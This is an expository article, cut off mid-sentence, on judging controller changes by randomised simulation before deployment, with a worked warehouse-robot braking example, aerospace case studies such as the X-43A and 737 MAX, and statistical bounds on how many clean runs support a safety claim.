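# Testing a Controller Change in Simulation Under Random Perturbations Before Deployment

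## The proposed change, the sandbox and the argument for safety

In robots, vehicles, aircraft and many medical devices, software called the controller reads sensors and sends commands to motors, valves or pumps. Control engineers call the physical system it acts on, together with its surroundings, the plant. The two form a closed loop, in which a command changes the state of the plant, the sensors measure the new state, and the next command depends on that measurement. Engineers revise controllers throughout a machine's working life, and some machines now revise their own. Somebody has to judge whether a revised controller is safe before it runs on the hardware.

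A common way to test whether a controller change is safe is to run the candidate (the proposed controller, not yet deployed) in a high-fidelity simulator while the current controller stays in service. Each simulated trial, or run, departs from nominal conditions through perturbations, such as a more slippery floor, a lagging sensor or a weakened motor. A random number generator draws the perturbations for each run from a stated probability distribution. A run is clean if it satisfies the safety property, a precise condition such as "the robot stops before it reaches the obstacle". A rule called the gate then determines from the results whether the candidate is accepted or rejected.

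*Plan your Self-Adaptation! Ontology-Mediated Task and Architecture Co-adaptation Planning for Robots* (2026) contains a small example of randomised testing. It evaluates a planning method for an underwater robot that reorganises itself when conditions change. Each simulated mission lasts at most 250 seconds. The robot's starting position, the water's initial visibility and the times at which thrusters fail vary at random, so that the result doesn't depend on one lucky or unlucky set of parameters.

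### Kinds of change, and the trouble with trying them on the plant

The smallest change is a retuned gain, the number that sets how strongly the controller reacts to an error, but even this can have a large effect. If the gain is too high, each correction overshoots, the sensors measure the overshoot as a new error, and the loop can begin to oscillate more and more widely. Other changes replace the logic. For example, a disassembly robot might now switch tools or apply force differently when it meets a stuck screw. If the control policy is a neural network, retraining changes thousands or millions of weights at once, and no reviewer can tell from the weights how the controller will behave.

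Some controller changes follow a change in the machine itself. *Software Engineering for Self-Adaptive Robotics* (Sartaj, Esterle and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a main difference between robots, whose bodies may change during operation, and other self-adapting software, which mostly adapts by reconfiguring components or reallocating computing resources. *Robotic safe adaptation in unprecedented situations* (Larsen, Ali and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the *Gunnerus*, a Norwegian research ship that received new thrusters in 2015 and was lengthened by five metres in 2018. A precise model of the old ship exists, but it does not describe the longer one, for which data are scarce. Collecting the missing data is also risky, since the ship has to steer a zigzag course and needs clear water around it.

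The case against live trials is clearest when a robot is already damaged. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) considers a four-legged inspection robot that suffers a joint fault in an industrial facility. The robot could relearn to walk by experimenting, but continued experimenting might worsen the damage or endanger nearby equipment, so it may be right to stop adapting once the robot can reach a safe zone and wait for a mechanic.

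Live trials also seldom produce on demand the conditions most likely to expose a bad controller, such as a slick floor and a slow sensor at the same time. A simulator can produce these conditions thousands of times in an afternoon without breaking anything.

### The adaptation loop and its "Legitimate" step

When a machine proposes its own changes, its software needs a fixed place for testing them. The usual architecture is MAPE-K (Monitor, Analyse, Plan and Execute over shared Knowledge), a loop that Kephart and Chess of IBM described in 2003. *Verify, Augment, Improve* (Benecchi, Cardone and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a service robot that escorts patients and carries equipment in a hospital. Monitor reads the battery voltage, the positions of people and other features of the scene. Analyse predicts whether the present configuration will meet a requirement, such as keeping the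 probability of completing the mission above 0.9. If not, Plan looks for a better configuration among the available settings, which include the robot's speed (30 to 100 cm/s). Execute applies the new settings, and the Knowledge base holds the data and models that all four steps use.

The loop does not require a plan to be tested before the robot acts on it. Analyse and Plan must run quickly, so in the hospital example they rely on a surrogate, a light learned model that approximates a slow simulator. The surrogate can be wrong where its training data were sparse. Benecchi and colleagues worry most about false approvals, where the surrogate predicts success at a new speed but the battery is too low and the robot never reaches the patient. They check adaptations against a high-fidelity simulator in the background, after the fact, and retrain the surrogate around its mistakes. They report average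 gains of 6.89% and 10.88% across two test subjects. Retraining improves later decisions, but the faulty one has already taken effect.

RoboSAPIENS, the European research project that Larsen and colleagues describe, moves the check earlier by inserting a step called Legitimate between Plan and Execute, which turns MAPE-K into MAPLE-K. Before the robot acts on the plan, Legitimate has to establish that the robot can still do its job safely under explicitly stated assumptions. For the project's small demonstration robot, a TurtleBot 4, the intended methods are simulation and model checking, in which a program searches every reachable state of a finite model for one that violates a property. Larsen and colleagues put "guarantee" in quotation marks when they describe the outcome. If the sensor readings are false, the whole loop, including Legitimate, uses wrong information. Larsen and colleagues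 therefore add a separate checker that monitors the assumptions while the robot operates.

The 2024 paper was a plan written in the project's first year. The most concrete result since then is a formal model of the loop in *Formal Architectural Patterns for Adaptive Robotic Software* (Baxter, van Acker and colleagues, 2025). In the model, Legitimate waits for a plan, runs the verification supplied by the developer, and either accepts the plan, which starts Execute, or rejects it and returns to Plan. Baxter and colleagues rule out using a neural network for Legitimate because neural networks cannot always ensure compliance with safety requirements. They also rule out adapting Legitimate, although a further loop may adapt Plan. The second restriction matters for any gate because, if the system could retrain its own gate, the gate might drift towards approving whatever the planner tends to propose.

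A formal model of this sort specifies the order of events but not what the check must test. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026), for example, lists four properties to verify for the MAPE-K loop of a robot that unscrews laptop screens: one component always answers a request for an image, the planning state is reachable, the planner never deadlocks, and it never gets stuck in endless internal activity. A robot could satisfy all four and still damage the screen with its screwdriver.

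Baxter and colleagues also built a working loop. Their TurtleBot navigates by lidar, a laser range scanner, and debris may block part of the scanner's view. The adaptation makes the robot spin as it travels, so that the clear part of the scanner sweeps the blind sector. They tested a range of mock obstructions in Gazebo, a robotics simulator, and then obstructed the real lidar. The robot navigated effectively in many heavily obstructed scenarios, at reduced speed. Two faults appeared on the hardware that had not appeared in simulation. Noise in the real scans registered as brief obstructions and triggered needless spinning. The lidar's driver software also departed from its specification, which made it hard to distinguish an obstruction from an object out of range. Neither fault did harm on a small indoor robot. They do not report how many unsafe plans Legitimate stopped or let through, so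 the trial is evidence that the architecture runs, but little evidence of how well it filters.

Other work from the project prepares the tests that Legitimate will need. *UAMTERS* (2026) applies mutation analysis, which plants deliberate faults and counts how many a test suite catches. *Search-based Generation of Waypoints for Triggering Self-Adaptations in Maritime Autonomous Vessels* (2025) generates ship routes that should trigger an adaptation, to check whether Plan and Legitimate handle it properly. *Vision Language Model-based Testing of Industrial Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) describes related tests, in simulation, of a mobile robot from the Spanish manufacturer PAL Robotics, which did not yet carry the MAPLE-K loop. A work plan published by NTNU, the Norwegian university in the project, schedules validation on four laboratory-scale cases for months 21 to 36 of the project (September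 2025 to December 2026), so trials that could measure Legitimate's error rate are only now under way.

### A warehouse robot that drives faster

An invented case small enough to compute by hand makes the argument easier to inspect. A warehouse robot drives at 1.5 m/s. Its operator wants more deliveries per hour and proposes 2.0 m/s, with no other change to the controller. The robot's sensors register an obstacle at a distance of 1.1 m. During a delay τ the robot rolls on at full speed v while the software processes the reading and the brakes engage. It then decelerates at μg, where μ is the friction between wheels and floor and g is 9.81 m/s², and so covers a further v²/(2μg). The stopping distance is

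d = vτ + v²/(2μg),

and the safety property is d ≤ 1.1 m. In each run the simulator draws τ uniformly between 0.1 and 0.3 s and, independently, μ uniformly between 0.4 and 0.8. A real high-fidelity simulator would also represent tyres, payload and motor dynamics. In the example the formula stands in for all of that.

| Conditions | Current controller, 1.5 m/s | Candidate, 2.0 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Middle of the ranges (τ = 0.2 s, μ = 0.6) | 0.49 m | 0.74 m |
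| Worst corner (τ = 0.3 s, μ = 0.4) | 0.74 m | 1.11 m |

The candidate needs as much floor under ordinary conditions as the current controller needs under the worst conditions. With the worst combination of delay and friction, it exceeds the limit by about one centimetre. It fails only when the delay is above roughly 0.295 s and friction is below roughly 0.408, and only about half the combinations in that range cause a failure. The failure probability, meaning the chance that a run drawn from the stated distribution violates the safety property, is about 0.00023, or one run in 4,300. The current controller never fails under these conditions. A gate based on only a few hundred random runs would most likely miss the candidate's failures.

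### What makes the simulator a sandbox

"Sandbox" has several meanings in engineering and law. Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, define it as a controlled and instrumented environment for testing a system under bounded risk, with explicit means of isolation, monitoring, intervention and evidence capture. They write it as a tuple, S = (U, E, B, C, M, I, A, R), which fits the warehouse robot as follows:

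- U, the system under test, is the candidate.
- E, the environment, is the simulated robot body, floor and obstacle.
- B, the boundary, keeps every command away from real motors.
- C holds the controllable variables, here τ and μ.
- M, the monitoring layer, records the stopping distance.
- I covers interventions such as a reset or an emergency stop.
- A is the evidence left behind: software versions, random seeds, traces.
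- R is the residual risk, which includes the risk that results fail to carry over to the real floor.

A security container overlaps with only one of these items, the boundary. It limits which files, networks and privileges a program can use, so it can keep a faulty candidate from sending commands to the working fleet. It provides no information about braking.

A digital twin is a model that exchanges data with a particular physical asset, often throughout the asset's life. *Out of Distribution Detection in Self-adaptive Robots with AI-powered Digital Twins* (2025) uses one during operation to support Monitor and Analyse by warning of unfamiliar conditions. A twin can also serve as a test environment. In *OperAItor* (2026), software for running a chemical plant under faults copies the plant's current state and simulates the next 30 minutes under each candidate plan and under no action. Including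 no action is useful because keeping the current controller has consequences too. But the plant in that benchmark is itself a simulation, and the twin uses the same physical model and underlying state. The twin and plant therefore agree by construction, and no simulator of a real warehouse can match the warehouse in this way. *OperAItor* also claims no formal guarantee beyond the 30 minutes it simulates.

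Lawyers and regulators use "sandbox" in yet another sense. A regulatory sandbox, such as those the EU's AI Act provides for, is a supervised legal arrangement for limited trials. It produces approvals and reports, and Singh and colleagues warn against treating participation as technical proof. A run-time supervisor differs from all of these because it monitors the controller after deployment and steps in when something goes wrong, whereas the testing sandbox is used before release.

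### From clean runs to "safe to deploy"

Singh and colleagues propose a fixed form for any sandbox result, which states the sandbox, the assumptions, the system, the property it satisfied, the set of scenarios and the uncertainty. They write that such a result "supports, but does not by itself prove" a claim about deployment. For a changed controller, inferring the deployment claim from the sandbox result depends on six premises.

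1. The perturbations cover what the plant will meet. If a spill lowers μ to 0.3, a value outside the tested range, the candidate overruns at any delay above about 0.21 s.
2. The runs are numerous enough to reveal failures at the rate that matters. For the candidate this means a rate of one in thousands.
3. The simulator responds as the plant does. Real brakes build up force gradually, which adds distance that the formula leaves out. The difference between the two responses is the reality gap.
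4. The check detects the harm that matters. A comparison of d with 1.1 m registers nothing if hard braking throws the load off the robot's deck.
5. Nobody fitted the candidate to the test, and it does not behave differently in it. An engineer who tries forty settings against the same random draws and keeps the best one has a clean record that partly reflects the selection.
6. The conditions tested persist after release. A new floor coating or a software update that lengthens the delay would make the old runs evidence about a different robot.

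The argument needs all six together. A million runs do not make up for a wrong friction range, and a perfect physics engine does not repair a check that looks for the wrong harm. Singh and colleagues turn this into a weakest-link rule. They grade each dimension of the evidence as Absent, Weak, Moderate or Strong, pick out the set Rel(D) of dimensions whose failure alone would invalidate the deployment claim D, and give the claim the lowest grade in the set:

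E(D) = min e(d), taken over all d in Rel(D).

Singh and colleagues apply the grading to a common inference in autonomous driving, that a system with a high success rate in the CARLA driving simulator is ready for city streets. They grade control over the scenarios Strong and fidelity Moderate. Timing and transfer to the real world are both Weak, so the claim is Weak, and more success in CARLA cannot raise that grade. A more realistic test does not always support a stronger claim. For an attack detector tested on SWaT, a physical water-treatment testbed with real pumps and controllers, they grade six dimensions Strong. They still grade the claim that the detector would protect a different plant Weak, because the testbed has only one plant layout and one fixed set of attacks.

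The rule has weaknesses, some of which its inventors acknowledge. They assigned the grades themselves, without an independent panel. The verdict depends on which dimensions are included in Rel(D). They tie that choice to published safety standards where these exist, but the mapping must be argued in each case. They also note that earlier work on the credibility of simulations considered a single aggregate of this kind and decided against it.

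Doubts about the premises also add up. It is safer to treat the minimum as an upper bound, although Singh and colleagues describe it as a conservative lower bound. If each of the six premises independently has a 90% chance of being true, the minimum is 90%, but the chance that all six hold is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. A candidate with no glaring weakness can still have a poor case for deployment, so the operator of the warehouse robot would have to consider the premises jointly as well as one at a time.

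## Choosing which perturbations to randomise, and from what distribution

The simulated warehouse varies delay and friction, each within a range an engineer chose. Clean runs support a claim about delay and friction within those ranges. The first of the six premises is that the ranges also cover what the robot will meet on the real floor.

### What a test can vary

Most perturbations belong to one of seven types.

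| Type of perturbation | Example for the warehouse robot |
|---|---|
| Physical parameter | Floor friction, brake strength, mass of the load |
| Initial state | Speed and heading when the obstacle comes into range |
| External force | A sloping floor, a box that slides during braking |
| Sensor error | A distance reading that is 5 cm too long |
| Delay | A late sensor reading |
| Component fault | A dead brake, a frozen sensor |
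| Other agents | A person who walks towards the robot |

*A Simulation Evaluation Suite for Robust Adaptive Quadcopter Control* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) implements several of these for a four-rotor drone. Gusts come from the Dryden model, a standard description of turbulence that produces a continuously changing wind from a mean speed and a variance. A payload of random mass attaches to a random point on the drone, or drops off, at a random time. Each rotor's thrust is multiplied by its own factor, 1 + U(−δ, δ), where U(−δ, δ) is a random number drawn uniformly between −δ and δ. In one run the factors were 1.12, 0.71, 1.28 and 1.20, so the controller had to fly a drone with one weak rotor and three strong ones. The suite also delays every command by a fixed time, which is increased in small steps. One controller could still fly a circle with a delay of 0.06 s but failed at 0.07 s.

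The name of a perturbation can suggest a broader test than the one actually run. For example, a test plan that lists "rotor faults" may cover only weak rotors. Setting a rotor's factor to zero does not reproduce a dead rotor, which would also remove the drone's control over turning and add uneven drag. Zhang and colleagues point this out and leave complete rotor failure for later work.

Other agents are hard to represent because the simulator needs a model of how they behave as well as a range of numbers. The obstacle in the warehouse simulation stands still, but the result changes if it is a person walking towards the robot at 1 m/s. With delay and friction in the middle of their ranges, the candidate controller needs 0.74 m and 0.54 s to stop. The person walks 0.54 m in that time, which brings the total to 1.28 m, and the two collide. With the current controller, the robot and the person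 together cover 0.95 m under the same conditions, and the robot stops in time. A real person might step aside or might be looking at a phone, and the test designer has to decide how often each happens.

### From a random draw to a run

At the start of each run, the test software draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each varied quantity and maps it onto that quantity's range. If the numbers are 0.35 for delay and 0.10 for friction, then τ = 0.1 + 0.35 × 0.2 = 0.17 s and μ = 0.4 + 0.10 × 0.4 = 0.44. With these values, the candidate stops in 0.80 m and the run is clean. Delay and friction stay fixed for the whole run, but the software must draw new sensor noise at every time step and choose a random start time for a fault. The software also stores the seed, the number from which the random number generator computes its whole sequence, so that an engineer can replay any failed run exactly.

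Drawing each parameter independently can produce machines that could not exist. If a drone's mass and its inertia (its resistance to being turned) each vary by 50% either way, some draws combine a lighter drone with a larger inertia. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by drawing one scale factor for the length of the rotor arms and deriving the other parameters from it. Mass grows with the cube of the length, inertia with the fifth power and drag with the square, so a drone with arms 10% longer is 33% heavier and has 61% more inertia. They then add up to 20% independent noise to every parameter, since real drones do not follow the scaling laws exactly.

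Sampling perturbations independently can also make combinations that tend to occur together appear too rarely. When τ and μ are independent, both fall into the worst tenth of their ranges in 1% of runs. If cold, damp mornings cause both slow brakes and slippery floors, the true figure could be close to 10%.

### Uniform, measured and widened ranges

A uniform distribution makes every value between two limits equally likely. An engineer who knows only that friction lies between 0.4 and 0.8 can hardly justify a more elaborate choice. But friction on real floors does not follow a uniform distribution, so the candidate's failure probability of one in 4,300 in simulation does not predict how often the robot will overrun in the warehouse.

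A distribution fitted to measurements can support such a prediction, as long as conditions stay the same. But it can also make failures too rare to appear in the test. If a month of logs from a dry floor fits a bell curve centred on 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the candidate's failure probability falls to about two in a million. Logs can also miss rare conditions. If one stop in 1,000 happens on a wet patch, a log of 500 stops has a 61% chance of containing none. And the robot gathered its logs at 1.5 m/s, so they contain no evidence about how its brakes behave at 2.0 m/s.

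The next table shows how much the result depends on the distribution. Every row uses the same candidate and the same distribution of delays.

| Friction μ | Candidate's failure probability | Current controller's |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve, centre 0.6, standard deviation 0.05 | about 2 in 1,000,000 | effectively 0 |
| Uniform, 0.4 to 0.8 | about 1 in 4,300 | 0 |
| Uniform, 0.3 to 0.8 | about 1 in 23 | 0 |
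| Always 0.3 (wet patch) | about 45% | 0 |

The stopping formula gives a braking distance of 2.0²/(2 × 0.3 × 9.81) = 0.68 m from 2.0 m/s on the wet patch, where μ = 0.3. That leaves 0.42 m for the delay, which the robot covers in 0.21 s. Delays are uniformly distributed from 0.1 to 0.3 s, so about 45% of them are too long for the robot to stop in time. The current controller needs at most 0.83 m on the same patch, so it always stops in time.

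A simulator that draws friction between 0.4 and 0.8 never produces a stop on this wet patch. Even after a billion runs, the operator would still estimate the failure rate at one in 4,300. If only 1% of real stops happen on wet floor, the overall failure rate is about one in 210, twenty times the simulated rate.

Engineers can also widen a range until the controller fails. At the longest delay, the candidate starts to overrun when the friction coefficient μ drops to 0.41, and the current controller starts to overrun when μ drops to 0.18. The difference is the margin lost by increasing the speed, and engineers can measure it without knowing how often the floor is wet.

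The drone testbed automates this procedure by raising the intensity of a perturbation until the success rate falls to a chosen threshold, such as 10%, or the intensity reaches a set maximum. Zhang and colleagues count a flight as failed if the drone strays more than 5 m from its path. Without perturbations, all seven controllers in the library completed every flight. When gusts were raised from 0 to 5 m/s, three controllers kept a 100% success rate, but their position and heading errors grew, which the success rate alone would not have shown. When the maximum payload was raised to twice the drone's own mass, the performance of a non-adaptive controller fell markedly, while two adaptive ones kept high success rates.

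A failure rate measured under widened ranges doesn't predict the failure rate in deployment either. A gate that required zero failures at μ = 0.15 would reject the controller that already works in the warehouse. It makes more sense to measure the failure probability under the best available estimate of real conditions and, separately, the point at which each controller fails.

### Randomising to train and randomising to test

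Developers of learned controllers also use random perturbations in training, to shape the controller rather than to test a finished one. In this practice, called domain randomisation, they vary the simulator's friction, masses and delays from one episode to the next so that the controller cannot specialise in a single setting. Zhang and colleagues mention it among the techniques that have helped controllers trained in simulation to fly real drones.

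A test that reuses the training distribution overstates the candidate's robustness, because training rewards good performance on that distribution but doesn't reward keeping a margin beyond its limits. Suppose a learning algorithm sets the warehouse robot's speed and is trained on the original ranges of delay and friction, with a reward for fast deliveries and a prohibitive penalty for any overrun. The best speed is then just under 1.99 m/s, at which the robot stops in exactly 1.1 m under the worst combination of delay and friction in those ranges. This controller never fails on new draws from the same ranges, but it overshoots in 42% of stops on the wet patch.

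Testing with new random seeds can reveal that a controller has overfitted to particular draws, but it cannot reveal a weakness just beyond the limits that training and testing share. Finding such a weakness requires ranges wider than those in training, or limits from a different source, such as floor measurements that the training team never used.

### Why one parameter at a time is not enough

A simple sensitivity check moves one parameter at a time to its extreme and leaves the others at their middle values. The candidate controller passes this check, stopping in 0.94 m with the longest delay and ordinary friction, and in 0.91 m with the lowest friction and an ordinary delay. When both extremes occur together, it needs 1.11 m and overruns.

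In the stopping formula the two effects add up, so a careful engineer could have predicted the overrun from the separate results. The combined effect is harder to predict in a feedback loop, where a slightly slow motor and a slightly high gain may each be harmless alone but can together make an oscillation grow.

### The loss of the X-43A's booster

The X-43A was a small unmanned NASA aircraft for testing a scramjet, an engine that burns fuel in air flowing through it faster than sound. A B-52 bomber carried it up on the nose of a booster rocket, which was needed to bring it to test speed. The booster was a modified first stage of the Pegasus rocket with its own control system. On the first flight, on 2 June 2001, the booster went out of control before the X-43A had flown on its own.

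According to the X-43A Mishap Investigation Board's *Report of Findings X-43A Mishap* (2003), the vehicle began to roll back and forth 2.5 times a second about 11.5 s after release, and each roll was larger than the last. The rudder motor stalled at about 13 s, and half a second later the air loads overwhelmed the right-hand fin. Range control ended the flight 48.6 s after release.

Part of the modelling came from Pegasus, but the flight conditions were well outside those in which Pegasus had flown. Weight limits on the B-52 had led the programme to choose a lower trajectory. When control failed, the booster was at about 6,800 m, whereas a typical Pegasus would have been at about 12,200 m. Near the speed of sound, the dynamic pressure (the pressure of the oncoming air, which determines the load on the fins) was 650 pounds per square foot, compared with about 300 for a typical Pegasus.

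The board found errors in the models themselves. The fin actuator model misrepresented some electronic and mechanical parts and made the system too stiff. Engineers had made a mistake entering wind-tunnel data into the aerodynamic model, misread other results because they had too little data, and left out how the heat shielding changed the vehicle's outer shape. The board also found "insufficient variations of modeling parameters" in the aerodynamics, the fin actuators and the control system.

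These errors led analysts to overstate the gain margin, the factor by which the loop's gain could rise before oscillations would grow. Before the flight, they had predicted a margin of 8 decibels in roll (a factor of about 2.5), above the required 6 decibels (a factor of 2). When the board's analysts corrected the models, the margin fell below 2 decibels (a factor of less than 1.26).

Even so, the corrected model was stable, so a single run with the right average values would have shown a vehicle that violated its requirement but flew. The analysts reproduced the loss only when they included all the modelling errors and also varied the parameters within their uncertainties. Wider random variation around the original, faulty models would not have been enough. A test therefore needs distributions with accurate central values and a spread that reflects the actual uncertainty.

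The board reconstructed this explanation without the wreckage, which sank in about 370 m of water and which nobody tried to recover. It relied on telemetry, new wind-tunnel and actuator tests, and a review of 613 possible faults, of which it judged eleven to be direct contributors and three to be potential contributors. A simulation adjusted afterwards to match a crash is weaker evidence than one that predicted it. NASA (2003) also withheld the two chapters with the detailed findings, partly because of export controls, so outsiders cannot check which ranges the original team used.

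### The research vehicle's 286 uncertainties

The research aircraft later flew twice, at Mach 6.8 in March 2004 and at Mach 9.6 in November 2004. *The X-43A Six Degree of Freedom Monte Carlo Analysis* (Baumann, Bahm and colleagues, 2007) describes how NASA tested the aircraft's control system beforehand by Monte Carlo analysis, which uses many simulated runs with random inputs. The simulator covered the flight from separation to splashdown and did not model the booster, so the analysis tested the aircraft's controller rather than the booster's. It does not show whether similar testing of the booster would have saved the first flight.

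The final analysis varied 286 parameters. Errors in the gyroscopes, accelerometers and their alignment accounted for 105 of them, the motors that moved the wings and rudders for 66, winds at different altitudes for 48 and aerodynamic coefficients for 17. The rest included the conditions at separation, the aircraft's mass and balance, and engine performance. One parameter was the month, which the simulator picked at random from all twelve, while the onboard software assumed the atmosphere of the planned flight month.

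The ranges came from measurement errors, the spread of test data or engineering judgement. The tool drew most parameters independently but rejected physically impossible sets of values, such as inconsistent moments of inertia, and drew again. It used mainly uniform distributions, which the team regarded as the most conservative choice because they produce more cases where several parameters are extreme at once. A uniform draw falls in the worst tenth of its range 10% of the time, compared with about 0.7% for a draw from a bell curve cut off at three standard deviations. In 1,600 runs, two particular parameters would both fall in their worst tenth about 16 times with uniform draws and probably never with the bell curve.

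Even uniform draws cover very little of such a space. If each of 286 parameters can take its lowest or highest value, there are about 10⁸⁶ corners, and 1,600 uniform runs put any three given parameters in the worst tenth of their ranges together only once or twice. In one set of results, peak vertical acceleration during the descent from about Mach 8 to splashdown averaged 1.76 g across runs but reached 5.56 g in one of them. Baumann and colleagues settled on 1,600 runs for the second flight because statistics such as the largest acceleration had levelled off by then. Levelling off is a sensible check on ordinary behaviour, but it gives little information about failures too rare to have appeared yet.

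Besides random draws, they tested combinations of the twelve uncertainties that affected the flight most, set at or beyond their expected limits. The angle of attack (the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air) at separation ranked first. These few severe cases also gave a quick check whenever someone changed the control laws or the guidance. The analysis left out component failures because most parts of the aircraft had no backup, so its clean results held only if everything on board worked.

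Both flights met their objectives, and most of the measurements lay within the range of the simulated runs. The exceptions are instructive:

- When the engine's inlet door opened on the Mach 7 flight, the nose pitched up. The simulation had predicted that it would pitch down.
- In the recovery manoeuvre after the engine test, the aircraft's nose oscillated about 0.65 times a second. No simulated run had shown a sustained oscillation there, and the cause remains partly unexplained.
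- On the Mach 10 flight, air unexpectedly flowed through the closed engine and pushed the nose down, and igniter fluid apparently caught fire during venting. The wings had to deflect further than in any simulated run, down to about Mach 5.

After the first of these flights, the team used the flight data to increase the uncertainties in the engine model, and on the next flight the pitch-up when the door opened fell within the simulated range. They could not do the same for the airflow or the fire, because nobody had thought to vary them.

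Baumann and colleagues credit the Monte Carlo analysis with making the control system robust to these surprises. Two flights without a comparison are not enough to establish that, although the wide ranges plausibly left some margin for events outside the model. Baumann and colleagues also warn that supposedly conservative ranges can create a false sense of security.

### Faults that enter through a sensor or a memory cell

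Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, involved a perturbation that the relevant simulator tests had left out. The aircraft's new control software, MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), tilted the horizontal stabiliser to push the nose down when a sensor reported too high an angle of attack. On each flight, a false reading from one sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly. The crashes killed 346 people.

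*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes how Boeing tested an unwanted activation of MCAS. In an engineering simulator, Boeing moved the stabiliser at the rate and for the time that MCAS would have, and pilots assessed the result. Boeing classified the hazard as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". When the company revised MCAS in March 2016, pilots repeated the assessment in a simulator and the classification stayed the same.

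These tests injected the stabiliser's movement but not the false sensor reading that could cause it. In a real aircraft, a false angle-of-attack reading also sets off the stick shaker, which warns of a stall by vibrating the control column, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagree. The pilots in the simulator had none of these distractions. The NTSB found that the crews on the accident flights, who faced a combination of alerts and indications, did not carry out the runaway-stabiliser procedure immediately, although Boeing had assumed they would. A third crew, on the flight before the first crash, had the same fault and landed safely after switching off the stabiliser's electric trim.

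These piloted assessments tested a chosen failure, with no random draws. More repetitions with random timings and speeds would have had the same defect, because the tests did not include the false reading. A fault injected at its source reaches everything that depends on that source. We cannot know whether a more complete test would have changed the classification, especially since three crews responded to similar faults in three different ways.

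There is less evidence about the Airbus A320 software withdrawn in November 2025. According to preliminary data in BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a JetBlue A320 pitched down in cruise for four or five seconds on 30 October, probably while control was passing from one of its elevator and aileron computers to another. *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026) reports that 22 people had minor injuries. The suspected cause is a single-event upset, in which a high-energy particle changes a stored value. Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data the flight controls need.

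The European regulator, EASA, required operators to replace software version L104 with L103+ before the next flight. *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which updates that order, still describes the computer's malfunction only as a "possible contributing factor". EASA warns that, in the worst case, an uncommanded elevator movement could exceed the aircraft's structural limits.

Neither EASA nor Airbus describes in these notices what tests L104 had passed, so the case does not prove that its developers neglected radiation. A simulator of wind, weight and aerodynamics leaves out memory corruption caused by radiation, because it normally runs the candidate on an ordinary computer with intact memory. To learn whether a new version tolerates corrupted values as well as the old version did, engineers have to corrupt values in both versions while they run, including during a handover between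 computers.

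## What a number of clean runs proves

Suppose the operator keeps the original ranges of delay and friction, under which the candidate overruns in about 2.3 of every 10,000 simulated stops. The operator doesn't know this rate and has to infer it from runs. A test of 1,000 runs has about a 79% chance of showing no overruns, since (1 − 0.00023)^1,000 ≈ 0.79. Yet if the warehouse's robots make 10,000 stops a day in the same conditions, the candidate will overrun about twice a day. Whether the test has enough runs, the second of the six premises, therefore depends on the failure rate the operator needs to rule out.

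### The zero-failure bound

Let p be the candidate's unknown failure probability. One run is clean with probability 1 − p, so N independent runs are all clean with probability (1 − p)^N. This chance shrinks as p grows. If p were ε or more, a perfect record would have a chance of at most (1 − ε)^N. N clean runs therefore show that p is below ε with confidence 1 − (1 − ε)^N. For a required confidence C, the operator needs

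N ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − ε).

| Failure probability to rule out | Clean runs for 95% confidence | Clean runs for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

For small ε, it takes about 3/ε clean runs to show with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below ε, which statisticians call the rule of three. Equivalently, n clean runs rule out failure probabilities above about 3/n. A thousand clean runs rule out probabilities above 0.3%, but a 0.3% failure probability would still mean 30 overshoots daily at 10,000 stops a day. The operator would need about 12,900 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the candidate's failures. Showing that overshoots would occur less than once a year would take about 11 million clean runs, and the candidate would fail about 2,500 times in that many runs.

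The formula assumes independent runs. Simulated runs are independent if each gets fresh random draws, but ten stops on one simulated floor with one friction value do not count as ten independent runs. Independence is harder to justify for trials on a working machine, where two stops a minute apart may share the same wet patch. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, derive cautious bounds that account for an assessor's doubts about independence when the tests show no failures.

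### When some runs fail

If k of the N runs fail, the Clopper-Pearson interval gives exact limits. For 95% confidence, the upper limit p_U and the lower limit p_L solve

Σ (i = 0 to k) C(N, i) p_U^i (1 − p_U)^(N−i) = 0.025,

Σ (i = k to N) C(N, i) p_L^i (1 − p_L)^(N−i) = 0.025,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of N. At the upper limit, a test would produce k failures or fewer only 2.5% of the time. At the lower limit, it would produce k or more only 2.5% of the time.

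If 2 of 10,000 runs fail, the interval extends from 0.24 to 7.2 failures per 10,000. For the warehouse, this means between one overshoot every four days and seven a day. Failures also increase the number of runs needed to support a given claim. To show a failure probability below 0.1% at 95% confidence, the operator needs 2,995 runs if none fail but about 4,740 if one does.

Engineers sometimes want to fix the margin of error before they see any results. Hoeffding's inequality states that the observed failure rate differs from p by δ or more with probability at most 2·exp(−2Nδ²), whatever p is. For a margin δ and a permitted error probability α, it follows that

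N ≥ ln(2/α) / (2δ²).

Hoeffding's inequality requires 18,445 runs to estimate a failure probability to within one percentage point at 95% confidence, and about 1.8 million to estimate it to within a tenth of a point. It requires more runs than necessary for rare failures because it has to cover the worst case, a failure probability near one half. Estimating the candidate's rate to within 1 in 10,000 takes 184 million runs with the inequality, but about 89,000 with an approximation that uses the small variance of rare events. The inequality is more useful for average scores on a bounded scale, such as the fraction of a route that a vehicle completes.

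### The worst run as a bound

Pass-or-fail counts leave out how close each run came to failing. Let M be the longest stopping distance in N runs, and let d be the distance that a new run would exceed with probability exactly ε. M is less than d only if all N runs stopped short of d, which happens with probability (1 − ε)^N. So with confidence 1 − (1 − ε)^N, a new run from the same distribution will exceed M with probability at most ε.

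This is the simplest case of the scenario theorem, which comes from robust control, the design of controllers that tolerate uncertainty about the plant. The general theorem concerns convex optimisation problems (in which any local optimum is also the global one) with d adjustable numbers, where each random draw adds a constraint. An engineer solves the problem for N sampled constraints. The probability that the solution violates a new constraint then exceeds ε with a chance of at most

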